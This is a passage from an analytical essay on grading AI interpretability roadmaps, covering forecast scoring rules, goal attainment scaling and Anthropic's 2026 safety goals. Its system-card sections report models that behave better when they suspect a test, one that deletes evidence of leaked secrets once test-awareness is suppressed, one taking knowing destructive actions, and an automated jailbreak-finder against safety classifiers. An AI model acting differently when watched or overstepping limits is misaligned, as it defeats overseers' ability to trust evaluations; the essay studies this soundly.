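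The same ten verdicts make the forecaster look excellent and the paper look disappointing because the Brier score measures how close the probabilities came to the outcomes, while Casper's formula measures how far the outcomes exceeded or fell short of the probabilities. A commenter on his post compared the paper to a profitable company whose share price drops because investors had hoped for more.

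### How disappointing is −0.74?

A paper can only do a whole number of things, so it had to score above or below Casper's expectation of 3.74. If the items are independent, his probabilities imply a 25% chance of the exact combination that occurred, which is higher than for any other combination, and a 43% chance that the paper would do three items or fewer. A score of −0.74 is therefore well within the range Casper should have considered normal.

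The score also depends on whose expectations the grader uses. Suppose another forecaster had agreed with Casper on items 1 to 3 but given each of the other seven a 1% chance. Her expected total would have been 2.81, so the paper would have scored +0.19, slightly better than expected. She would also have been a more accurate forecaster than Casper, with a better Brier score of 0.004. A third forecaster who gave items 4 to 10 a 50% chance each would have scored the paper at −3.24.

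This creates an opportunity for abuse, since a critic can make any paper look bad by claiming to have expected a lot from it. The Brier score discourages such exaggeration. If a forecaster believes that an item has probability q but states p, the squared error she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p equals q. An honest forecast is her best strategy. With Casper's formula, the paper's expected score on the item is q − p, which simply gets worse as the stated probability rises. A grader who reports how a paper did against somebody's forecast should therefore publish the forecaster's Brier score too. The third forecaster's would have been 0.179, a warning not to take her disappointment too seriously.

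Casper's Brier score is less impressive than it looks. He wrote beforehand that items 1 to 3 had all happened in earlier interpretability research, so they were easy to predict. Anyone who gave those items 90% and the rest 10% would have scored 0.010. Based on his own probabilities, he should have expected a score of about 0.10. He did much better because every item went the way he considered likelier, which took some luck. Ten related questions about one paper are too few to show much about a forecaster's skill.

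### Two disputed verdicts

Changing one verdict from "not done" to "done" adds one point to the paper's score, whatever probability Casper gave the item. Since the paper was 0.74 points short, one such change would move the overall result from disappointment to success.

| Verdicts | Score for the paper | Brier score for Casper |
|---|---|---|
| Casper's own | −0.74 | 0.022 |
| Item 6 also counts as done | +0.26 | 0.072 |
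| Item 3 does not count as done | −1.74 | 0.082 |
| Both changes | −0.74 | 0.132 |

With both changes, the paper's score returns to its original value, because Casper's formula depends only on how many items the paper did. The Brier score becomes six times worse, because it also depends on which items the paper did.

Both items are open to dispute. Casper thought that Anthropic's experiments with safety-relevant features should count for item 3. But he had originally worded the item in terms of diagnosing or debugging a model, and his example was a study that removed unintended signals from a classifier. Finding a feature and turning it up is arguably neither diagnosis nor debugging. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, complained that the researchers had not tested whether adjusting their sycophancy features changed the model's results on sycophancy benchmarks. A strict grader could deny credit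 for item 3 on the same grounds.

Zack M. Davis, by contrast, questioned the failing verdict on item 6. He asked whether Casper thought the paper's steering examples were not practical, or only that they had not been shown to be competitive with other methods. Casper answered that the experiments were good, which was why he had accepted item 3, but that they failed items 6 and 10 because the researchers had picked edits that suited their features instead of starting from someone else's list, and had not compared their method with any of the many other ways to change a model's behaviour. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult because training an SAE takes so much computing power up front, but he did not think this excused the researchers from trying.

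Casper's reply is convincing as criticism of the paper but less secure as a reading of item 6. The original item was about "finding and manually fixing a harmful behavior", and its opening words did not require the method to outperform any alternative. Casper added that a fix would need to be competitive with screening the training data "in order to be useful", and he introduced items 4 to 10 as the kind of result that could show competitiveness. When he graded the paper, he described item 6 as *competitively* (his emphasis) finding and removing such a behaviour. The surrounding text supports his reading, but a charitable grader could have gone by the item's opening words.

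Casper wrote, forecast and graded the items, so he had an interest in the verdicts. Rejecting item 6 helped both his record as a forecaster and his case against the paper. Accepting item 3 also helped his record but weakened his case. This doesn't suggest that he was determined to mark the paper down, though an outside grader would have been more persuasive.

The list also left out what may have been the paper's main contribution, and a formula that adds up a fixed list gives no credit for unlisted results. Chris Leong, another commenter, thought it was important to know whether SAEs would work on a large model at all, and pointed out that independent researchers could not have run that experiment. He softened his criticism after reading the post's summary, but an eleventh item about scaling would have raised the paper's score to −0.44 if its probability was 70%, or to +0.06 if it was 20%.

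Casper went on to question Anthropic's motives. He was starting to suspect that "safety washing", or doing research to look responsible, explained the company's approach better than practical safety work did. He objected to general claims that he thought the evidence did not support, to the lack of peer review and to a policy document in which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz treated the problem of opaque models as solved. Cody Rushing replied that Anthropic's team had said clearly that much remained to be done, and Neel Nanda blamed the investment firm for the document. Casper called these points "basically fair", though he still expected that sweeping claims in the paper contributed to such misunderstandings. The score of −0.74 cannot help to settle this argument, because it shows only that a paper did less than one informed person expected, which could happen whatever the researchers'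 motives were.

### A bet on eight out of ten

A user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions, asked whether at least eight of Casper's ten items would be publicly achieved by May 26, 2025. The model had to be at least roughly as good as Claude Sonnet, for example no more than 20 points below it on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Any group could qualify, with any number of papers. Three items were already done, so others had to achieve at least five of the remaining seven.

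The Manifold market showed a 16% chance of success at one point before it closed. After the deadline, its creator wrote that they presumed it had not happened and gave people a short time to argue otherwise. The market resolved NO on June 2.

The market improves on the original forecast by setting a deadline, which covers everything published before it, whereas the contents of "the next paper" depend partly on how a team divides its results between papers. But the threshold of eight items, nearly the whole list, discards most of the information. The answer would be NO whether researchers had achieved three items or seven, and nobody had to check which. A NO shows only that researchers achieved fewer than eight items with SAEs within a year, which is much weaker than showing that they made no progress.

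### Shares and weights

The simplest formula is the share of aims met. The paper did three of Casper's ten items, or 30%. This requires no probabilities, but it treats checking whether features look coherent as equal to removing a harmful behaviour that nobody had seen before. Weights can correct this, and they can also produce almost any result:

| Weights | Score |
|---|---|
| All items equal | 3/10 = 30% |
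| Items 4 to 10 count three times as much as items 1 to 3 | 3/24 = 13% |
| Item 1 counts ten times as much as any other | 12/19 = 63% |
| Each item counts in proportion to how unlikely it was (1 − p) | 0.26/6.26 = 4% |

Each row suits a different question. Engineers who want a usable tool would put more weight on the later items, several of which require the SAE to beat another method. Scientists who mainly want to know whether the features in a large model make sense to people could justify giving item 1 a large weight. Weighting by unlikelihood rewards surprising results, so it gives almost no credit here, because Casper had expected everything the paper did.

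Unweighted items have the same problem, because whoever writes a list also chooses how finely to divide the aims. If Casper had split item 1 into five similar items, the paper would have done 7 of 14, or 50%, with the same experiments. Graders should therefore group closely related aims before counting them, and choose the weights before they know the results.

### Goal attainment scaling

The formulas so far treat each item as either done or not done. Psychologists and doctors have a method that gives partial credit within each aim and then combines the aims. Kiresuk and Sherman introduced it in *Goal Attainment Scaling* in 1968, at a mental health centre in Minneapolis. The centre's patients had very different problems, so a single test measured things unrelated to why many of them had come. Kiresuk and Sherman proposed giving each patient personal goals and putting the results on a common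 scale.

For each goal, staff describe possible outcomes before treatment begins. They assign 0 to the one they consider most likely, +1 and +2 to better ones, and −1 and −2 to worse ones. At least two of the descriptions must be precise enough for a stranger to tell whether the patient is above or below that point. A scale for Casper's item 6 might look like this:

| Score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| −2 | Researchers find no feature connected with the harmful behaviour |
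| −1 | They find one, but changing it does not affect the behaviour |
| 0 | They reduce the behaviour on examples they picked |
| +1 | They reduce it on an existing benchmark |
| +2 | They reduce it more than the best cheaper method does |

On this scale, a grader could give a steering demonstration with hand-picked examples a 0, rather than having to choose between full credit and none. Casper's insistence on baselines would still matter, but only in deciding between +1 and +2.

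If x is the score on each goal and w is the goal's weight, the combined score is

T = 50 + 10 Σwx / √[(1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²].

The formula assumes that each x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. The square root is then the standard deviation of the weighted sum. It depends on ρ, the average correlation between goals, because extreme totals are more common when goals tend to succeed or fail together. Dividing by the square root gives scores the same spread however many goals there are, so 10 points is always one standard deviation. A score of 50 means "as expected". Kiresuk and Sherman thought ρ = 0.3 would usually be good enough.

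Suppose a team has three equally important goals and scores −2, 0 and +1. The sum is −1, and the square root is √(0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9) = √4.8 ≈ 2.19. So T = 50 − 10/2.19 ≈ 45, which is slightly worse than expected. The choice of ρ hardly matters here, since T would be 44 with no correlation and 47 with perfect correlation.

Weights can matter more. In the clinicians' guide *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation*, Turner-Stokes describes a stroke patient with four goals. Her pain fell further than expected (+1), she woke at night and dressed herself as expected (0 for each), and she was not yet driving because her adapted car had not arrived (−1). She scores 50 with equal weights, but 53.1 with weights of 6, 6, 4 and 2 based on importance and difficulty, which Turner-Stokes calls better than expected. Turner-Stokes still considers equal weights perfectly adequate, because weights seldom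 make a big difference overall and weighting by difficulty can bias the result in perverse ways.

A score of 50 means only that a team did as well as somebody predicted, which is the method's biggest weakness for scoring roadmaps. A team that sets easy goals will score above 50, while an ambitious team may achieve more and score below 50. Turner-Stokes, who compares the method to measuring with a piece of elastic, recommends checking that a clinic's average over many patients is close to 50. But an interpretability team may have only a handful of goals in a year, too few for such a check.

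Kiresuk and Sherman had a better safeguard, because staff set the goals before patients were randomly assigned to treatments, so badly chosen goals affected every treatment equally. They warned against comparing scores over time, or between programmes that set their goals differently. Nobody assigns safety goals to AI companies at random, so a score of 55 for Anthropic and 45 for Google DeepMind would not show that Anthropic had done better work.

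*Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling*, a study of people in treatment for addiction, repeats other common criticisms, including subjective scoring and unequal distances between levels. The formula treats the step from −2 to −1 as equal to the step from +1 to +2, which may be wrong. Success on one goal can also cancel failure on another. If a tool is much better than expected at finding invented references (+2) and much worse at finding deception (−2), T is 50, but that average would not justify releasing a model.

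### Alternatives and joint aims

Whether success on one aim can make up for failure on another depends on how the aims are related. Suppose a roadmap has five aims, with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.3. The average, 0.14, is the expected share of the aims that will succeed. It is a sensible summary if each aim brings a separate benefit of about the same size.

If the aims are alternatives, so that any one of them would be enough, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one succeeds. When they are independent, this is

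1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.55.

If the team needs all five, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0 × 0.3 = 0. Depending on the formula, the same five numbers can lead to a verdict of "more likely than not", "probably not" or "impossible".

Independence is a strong assumption, because several aims may depend on the same unproven method. If the less likely aims could succeed only when the most likely one does, the chance of at least one success would fall to 0.30. If no two aims could succeed together, it would rise to 0.70. A grader who treats related aims as independent could therefore overestimate the value of having many, since a sixth aim that relies on the same method as the other five may barely raise the chance of at least one success.

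Most of the 19 theories of impact on Nanda's list are alternatives, so only one has to work. Averaging their scores would penalise him for including long shots, even though a long shot can only raise the chance that at least one works. But a single entry may contain several aims that must all be met. For example, Rohin Shah gives three conditions for an audit to help by gaining time, and all three must hold. If each has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is about 34%, but a grader who averaged them would report 70%.

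Partial credit raises the same problem after the results arrive. If the five numbers were credits earned rather than probabilities, a grader could report the average for aims with separate benefits (0.14), the highest for alternatives (0.3) or the lowest for joint aims (0). NASA uses the formula for joint aims when it gives a system the readiness level of its least ready part. That rule suits a safety argument in which every part has to hold, but it would be far too harsh on a list of alternatives.

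This distinction also gives Casper better grounds for disappointment than his own formula did. If items 4 to 10 were alternative ways for the paper to do something harder than a demonstration, his probabilities imply a 67% chance that it would do at least one, assuming independence, but it did none. But Casper had written beforehand that success on item 4 or 5 would not really count as interpretability. Without those two, the chance of at least one success falls to 48%, so the paper was slightly more likely than not to achieve none of the remaining items.

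### Credit for late results

All of these formulas can treat an aim met a month late as a failure. A pace ratio gives partial credit for late results. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) used one to grade AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 that describes, with many figures, how AI might develop through 2027. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their co-authors wanted to know how fast reality was moving compared with their scenario. A ratio of 1 means progress is on pace, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

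A simple formula for partial credit divides the time the forecast allowed by the time the result took. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared, and the scenario had a leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value by October, after about six months, so the ratio is roughly one-third. Without partial credit, the same forecast would have been a miss if judged only by its date and a success if judged only by the company's value at the end of the year.

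AI Futures put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on how the group averaged. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace, so counting every prediction equally gave that subject almost half the weight. The group preferred the category averages because they consider computing power less central to the pace of AI progress. This is a reasonable choice, and they published the alternative figures next to the ones they preferred, but readers who saw only the 84% figure would think progress was much closer to the scenario's pace than readers who saw only the 65%.

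Averages can also hide differences within a category. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that an 80% score combined revenue, which was ahead of the forecast, with company valuations, which were behind it.

The score also depends on the starting estimate and the predicted path. AI Futures later decided it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research in early 2025. By the end of the year, the speed-up had only reached about the level the group had originally assumed for the start. This lowered the pace score even though the group believed AI had made significant progress. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete, another measure, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path on its published graph, which contained an error.

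A pace ratio needs a dated aim, and most of the aims on Nanda's list don't have one. Amodei's goal does, 2027. Suppose Anthropic met it in April 2029, 48 months after he announced it. The charitable deadline allowed about 32 months, which gives a ratio of 0.67, and the strict one allowed about 20, which gives 0.42. If the goal were still unmet in April 2029, the ratio would have no final value, but the grader could say that it was below those figures and falling every month.

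It may be too generous to read a pace ratio of 0.67 as two-thirds of a success. Amodei wanted interpretability to mature before extremely powerful AI arrived. If such systems appeared in 2028, a tool that was ready in 2029 would have missed its main purpose, however useful it was afterwards. If they arrived in 2031, the delay would have mattered much less. The ratio would be 0.67 in both cases, so a grader should report it as a measure of speed and judge separately whether the result came in time.

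## Who does the grading: Anthropic's 2026 roadmap goals

Most interpretability aims have no appointed grader. Casper took on the job himself, and Amodei named nobody to judge his 2027 goal. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is unusual because the company promised from the start to grade its goals in public. One of those goals included an interpretability aim due in October 2026.

### How the Roadmap works

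The Roadmap dates from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptably low. The rewrite dropped that implied commitment and introduced a list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and adds that they are not hard commitments.

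The goals cover security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Each has a target date, and many have a stated confidence level, such as "moderate" or "high". When Anthropic completes a goal or changes it substantially, it moves the old wording to a public archive, *Previous goals* (2026), with the dates of each version and a note on the outcome. Anthropic also keeps a log of changes, which had 12 entries by October 19, including one that corrected a mistyped deadline. Employees and the board can read the whole Roadmap, while the public sees a version with some details removed.

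Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy had set its targets by asking what would make the risks low. Some of those targets, such as protecting models from state-backed thieves, looked impossible to reach in time without a long pause. Karnofsky concluded that goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. The new goals are not binding, so the main incentive to meet them is that missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews.

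By October 19, Anthropic had closed five goals:

| Goal | First target date | Outcome, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Completed on March 29 |
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Completed by April 2, with the follow-up goals "broadly achieved" by September 30 |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Completed as of July 8 |
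| Outdo outsiders at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Completed on October 6 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19 |

Anthropic recorded four goals as completed, one as retired and none as missed. A company that picks goals its staff think they can reach is likely to complete most of them, so a high completion rate is little evidence of how fast safety work is advancing.

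Anthropic can hardly miss some of the goals still in force. One is to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to, so Anthropic can miss it only by publishing nothing. Another, due on January 1, is "moving toward" full monitoring of the company's own AI development, and on a literal reading any step would count. The main security goal, due in July 2027, is firmer because Anthropic wants to make "a strong majority" of the improvements on a list, and anyone with the list could count how many it has made.

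### "Upholding Claude's Constitution"

On February 19, Anthropic set a goal of upholding Claude's Constitution, its public description of the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have. The company would keep the document current and check its training data against it. It would also run "alignment assessments" of its models, using interpretability alongside other techniques, and would aim for interpretability to give "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had high confidence in the other parts of the assessments but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, partly because applying interpretability to a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

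The aim includes a baseline but no threshold, so readers cannot tell how much signal would be meaningful. Anthropic wrote only that it would "aim to" get such a signal, so a very charitable grader could pass it for trying. That seems too generous, because Anthropic also said it was confident it would *achieve* the interpretability parts, and that confidence would make little sense if trying were enough.

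On July 10, Anthropic reworded a clause about the Constitution. Originally, it had 90 days to update the public text after a relevant internal update. Now the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new text. The company called this a clarification, though it also makes the 90 days start later. Anthropic made the change openly and dated it, which meets most of the test for revisions. The change did not affect the aim for interpretability, so a grader has only one version of that aim to consider.

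Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after its target date and published a closing note about what it had done:

| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported | Verdict on that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public Constitution current | It did | Met |
| Check a representative sample of training data | It did at first, found nothing new and stopped doing so routinely | Met, then dropped |
| Get signal from interpretability beyond behavioural methods | Interpretability has become an important part of the assessments and features in all recent system cards | Undecided |
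| Thoroughly red-team (try to break) its own alignment arguments | It did so with model organisms, though less extensively than it had intended | Partly met |

The interpretability goal was to add information. According to the note, Anthropic uses interpretability routinely, but routine use does not guarantee added information. Anthropic was also using interpretability before it set the goal. Its earlier system card for Claude Opus 4.5 had sections on interpretability studies of deception and of the model's awareness of being tested. Similar sections in later cards show that Anthropic continued an existing practice.

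The omission is more striking because Anthropic did compare its training-data checks with its existing reviews. It found that the checks caught nothing the reviews had missed, so it stopped running them routinely. The interpretability aim called for the same kind of comparison. Anthropic may have made one, but the closing note gives no result.

A "retired" goal counts as neither met nor missed. Anthropic said it wanted to spend more time thinking about which goals are most effective for alignment. That is sensible, but Anthropic gave this explanation after the deadline had passed. It had also promised to try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it could not carry them out. Outsiders cannot tell whether the shortfall in red-teaming influenced the decision.

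Retiring a goal also leaves its forecast ungraded. Suppose "moderate confidence" meant 60%. The squared error would be 0.16 if Anthropic met the interpretability aim and 0.36 if it missed, but if Anthropic retired the aim, there would be no outcome to score.

No dated alignment goal has replaced this one. Anthropic committed only to keep updating the public Constitution within 90 days. In the July version of its scaling policy, the company still plans alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" for models that can automate AI research, but that wording omits the comparison with behavioural methods.

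A grader who thinks every part had to succeed would call the goal missed, because Anthropic says the red-teaming fell short. "Partly met" would be fairer if the goal's parts have separate benefits. Either label would have been more informative than "retired".

### A goal with a stated test

On the day it retired the Constitution goal, Anthropic also closed its goal for internal red-teaming. The company uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It pays outsiders "bug bounties" for finding jailbreaks that get past these classifiers. The goal was to develop an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. In February, Anthropic specified that the test would be a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

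Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026. With 8 questions and 3 generations of classifier, there were 24 comparisons. According to Anthropic, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 comparisons are not independent, since a trick that beats one generation of classifier may also beat the next. But even counting only the 8 questions, a system no better than the best human would come out ahead on all of them 1 time in 256.

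A strict grader could still object to the scope, since the goal covered chemical and biological weapons but the reported comparison covered only biological ones. Beating the best submission on each question is also not quite the same as matching what everyone found together, because a large group may find many different weaknesses. And Anthropic did the judging, though it plans to publish a longer account. A grader can raise these objections only because Anthropic said what it would measure and then reported the result.

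Anthropic graded both this goal and the Constitution goal, so self-grading alone cannot explain why one verdict is so much clearer. The main difference is that the red-teaming goal came with a test. The company could have written one for interpretability too. For example, one team could assess a new model with behavioural methods and record its findings, and a second team could then use interpretability tools to look for anything the first had missed. Anthropic's researchers made a similar comparison when they tested natural language autoencoders in the auditing game, although that flaw had been planted.

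### A moved date and a broad verdict

The "moonshot" goal concerned computer security. Anthropic first promised to start one to three ambitious projects, and in April it set more detailed goals for the two it had chosen. One was a small trial of extreme security practices, such as isolated networks. Its first phase, due on May 15, was an inventory of the necessary components with an early analysis of costs and timelines. The other project, due on September 30, was a prototype of "provable inference", a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of model weights.

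On May 5, ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed it to September 30. The company said it was using the resources for its more general security goal, and that early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It kept both dates on the record, so the delay can be measured. The original schedule allowed 43 days from April 2 and the work took 181, which gives a pace ratio of 0.24. Anthropic chose to prioritize other work, so the low ratio is not evidence that the task was harder than expected.

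The final verdict is harder to interpret. Anthropic believed it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the security trial. It had gone beyond the first phase by building prototype environments, but had not focused on the physical security controls in the wider project. For provable inference, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which combines two different grades, "broadly achieved" and achieved "in full".

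Anthropic also renamed that project "inference verification", because the old name suggested a narrower approach than it now thinks necessary. The original goal was to prototype a technique for "reliably, provably" signing outputs. The prototype checks that outputs come from the right weights, and Anthropic reports that related work caught one harmless fault. A charitable grader could accept the prototype as a first version, but a strict one would need to know whether it provides proof or only strong evidence.

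### What the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit added

The closing note leaves it unclear whether interpretability added signal, so a grader has to look at the system cards. The best-documented case is the 2025 steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment predates the goal, so it cannot count towards meeting it, but it shows what success might look like.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test with 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave. In one, the model has been sharing a company's secret techniques with students and can delete the evidence during a maintenance window, when nobody will log its actions. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios. But in over 80% of them it remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on that belief.

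The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed connected with recognising tests. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. The researchers then reran the scenarios, suppressing one direction at a time by steering against it.

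The model mentioned tests less often whichever direction the researchers suppressed. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at 0% or rose to 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength, and the model still never misbehaved. This makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have produced the effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

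These percentages are rough. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 independent scenarios without misbehaving, so the original score of 0% does not mean the true rate was zero. The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering to make its effects as visible as possible without garbling the model's answers.

The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent, or only one or a few cases. In a test about financial crime, they stayed at zero. Anthropic took this as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 was fairly well aligned and that its good behaviour did not come only from recognising tests. The company could not rule out that the directions it suppressed combined awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing them weakened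 both.

Behavioural evidence had already raised the suspicion that awareness of tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception. The model's own remarks pointed to this, and Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule it out. The interpretability work added causal evidence and a rough idea of the size of the effect. It also covered cases in which the model did not mention being tested. In the scenario with the leaked techniques, the model originally refused to delete the files and said nothing about a test, but it deleted them once the researchers suppressed one of the directions. Interpretability therefore added real evidence, though more realistic scenarios might have revealed some of it without interpretability.

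### Evidence from the 2026 system cards

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shortly before it set the goal. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the card's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. Anthropic offered two explanations: the tests may have made the model look safer than it would be in real use, or the model may use the suspicion that it is being tested to recognise misuse, which would also protect real users. Mowshowitz thought it should not be very difficult to test which explanation was right.

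The card for the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.7, seems to contain the best evidence for the goal. According to the technology site AllThings.How, the model mentioned being evaluated in fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit. Yet when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. Testers who had read only the transcripts would have had little reason to expect this. Anthropic thought the finding needed more work and released the model before fully resolving it.

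Two June 2026 cards, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, add smaller findings. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability suggests the model is aware at the time that it is transgressing. Behavioural tests had revealed these actions but could not as easily distinguish knowing violations from mistakes. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

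Most of these findings concern awareness of tests. This matters because it determines how far anyone can trust the behavioural results, but it is only one of many things that could be wrong with a model. The findings are also hard to confirm, like the NLA measurements on Opus 4.6.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits but argues that it underestimates the model's awareness of being evaluated. It also objects that most of the evaluators come from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic had similarly asked Claude Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the alignment section. That review pointed out that Anthropic had prepared the assessment under time pressure and that questions about awareness of tests were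 still open.

On a charitable reading, Anthropic probably met the aim of getting meaningful added signal. The Opus 4.7 result came after the company had set the goal, and it added information that the main behavioural audit did not provide. A strict grader would want added signal in every assessment and evidence that the interpretation was correct, and the findings above do not meet that standard. Anthropic had grounds to claim more for interpretability than its closing note did, so it did not grade itself generously here.

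### The case for and against self-grading

Only Anthropic's staff knew how much red-teaming they had planned, so only they could report that it was less extensive than intended. The public record also lets readers compare every version of a goal with its outcome, which is impossible for most aims in interpretability.

Anthropic has reported its own failures before. In October 2024 it reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its scaling policy, and the review is still on its website (Anthropic, 2026). The lapses it listed included finishing some evaluations three days late, which an outsider might never have noticed. But Anthropic also judged for itself that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and it relaxed the rule it had broken, lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It said it wanted to avoid rushed work.

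Karnofsky's argument for softer goals also applies to grading. Under the old policy, he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other conclusion could have forced the company to pause. Honest answers should be easier to give when less is at stake. But he also relies on embarrassment and performance reviews to motivate staff, which gives them a reason not to record a missed goal as a failure. Karnofsky acknowledges that it is an open question whether the Roadmap will motivate people as strongly as the old commitments did.

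Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They call this "grading its own homework". They still support the Roadmap, because concrete near-term goals make it easier to assess the company's plans and progress. They suggest that Anthropic could also commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for each goal, which would show whether it had seriously attempted a goal it later missed.

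Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that aspirational goals are fine alongside firm commitments, but that Anthropic has no firm commitments because it can change its policy at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. He makes a similar complaint about its plan to justify safety with strong arguments: "They decide what is a good argument."

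Mowshowitz is right that the goals do not bind Anthropic, and the retirement of the Constitution goal shows how easily the company can withdraw one. But people can still grade a nonbinding goal. The red-teaming goal was no more binding than the Constitution goal, and it still produced a result that critics can examine. His objection is stronger when a goal is vague, because Anthropic then decides both what the goal meant and whether it was met.

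The scaling policy does not assign an outside grader to the Roadmap goals. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not the outcomes. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports must discuss missed goals and changes to the Roadmap, which should include the retirement of the Constitution goal. Outside experts may review these reports, but a full review is required only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. None of the outside commentators above grades each goal. Williams and Freund wrote before the first goal was due, and the LessWrong critique is about the evidence in a single system card.

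Anthropic has recently committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and giving them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. These evaluators would be well placed to judge whether interpretability adds information beyond the behavioural tests, because they could see what those tests had found before the interpretability researchers began.

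## A fair scoring procedure, applied to the 2022 list of theories of impact

Even an outside evaluator with full access to a company's tests would need grading rules, as would anyone working from public documents. The eight rules below address the problems of vague aims, revised aims, easy settings and self-grading.

### The rules

1. Choose the claims by a stated rule. A grader who picks freely can make almost any roadmap look good or bad.
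2. Quote the original wording and its date. Paraphrases drift, as when press reports dropped the word "interpretability" from Amodei's goal.
3. Write a strict and a charitable reading before looking at the results. Graders who already know the results tend to find the reading that suits the verdict they favour.
4. Allow "not scorable" as a verdict, and report how many claims receive it. Failing a vague claim would be unfair to its author, and leaving it out would hide how much of the roadmap nobody can check.
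5. Grade the old aim before any revised one. Otherwise a team can avoid every failure by changing its aims in time.
6. Use separate columns for delivery, evidence level, comparison with baselines and the research programme's own contribution. A single mark would let strength in one column hide weakness in another. The last column is there because outsiders may solve a problem that the programme had promised to solve.
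7. Use two graders who work separately, and publish their disagreements. If one passes a claim and the other fails it, an average would look like partial success, even if they agree on every fact and differ only over a word.
8. Hold critics' predictions to the same rules. If only supporters can fail, predicting failure costs nothing.

The verdicts below break two of these rules, because much of the evidence was public before the readings were written and no second grader has checked the results. Each verdict therefore includes the point on which another grader would be most likely to disagree.

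### Choosing four theories

Segerie singled out two of the four theories in his 2023 essay, theory 2 (better prediction of future systems) and theory 4 (auditing for deception). The discussion group that rated Nanda's list in 2022 ranked them seventh and second.

A random draw decided the other two theories, because critics choose their targets for a reason. The rule was to read RAND's table of random digits in pairs from the beginning and keep the first two new numbers between 1 and 19. According to *The RAND Corporation list of a million random digits*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, the table begins 1, 0, 0, 9. That gives theory 10 (norm setting) and theory 9 (interpretability tools in the loss function), which the discussion group had ranked twelfth and thirteenth.

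Anyone can repeat this draw, but a person who knew how the table begins could have picked the rule to get these numbers. Digits from a future public lottery would be safer. Four theories are also too few to support conclusions about the other fifteen.

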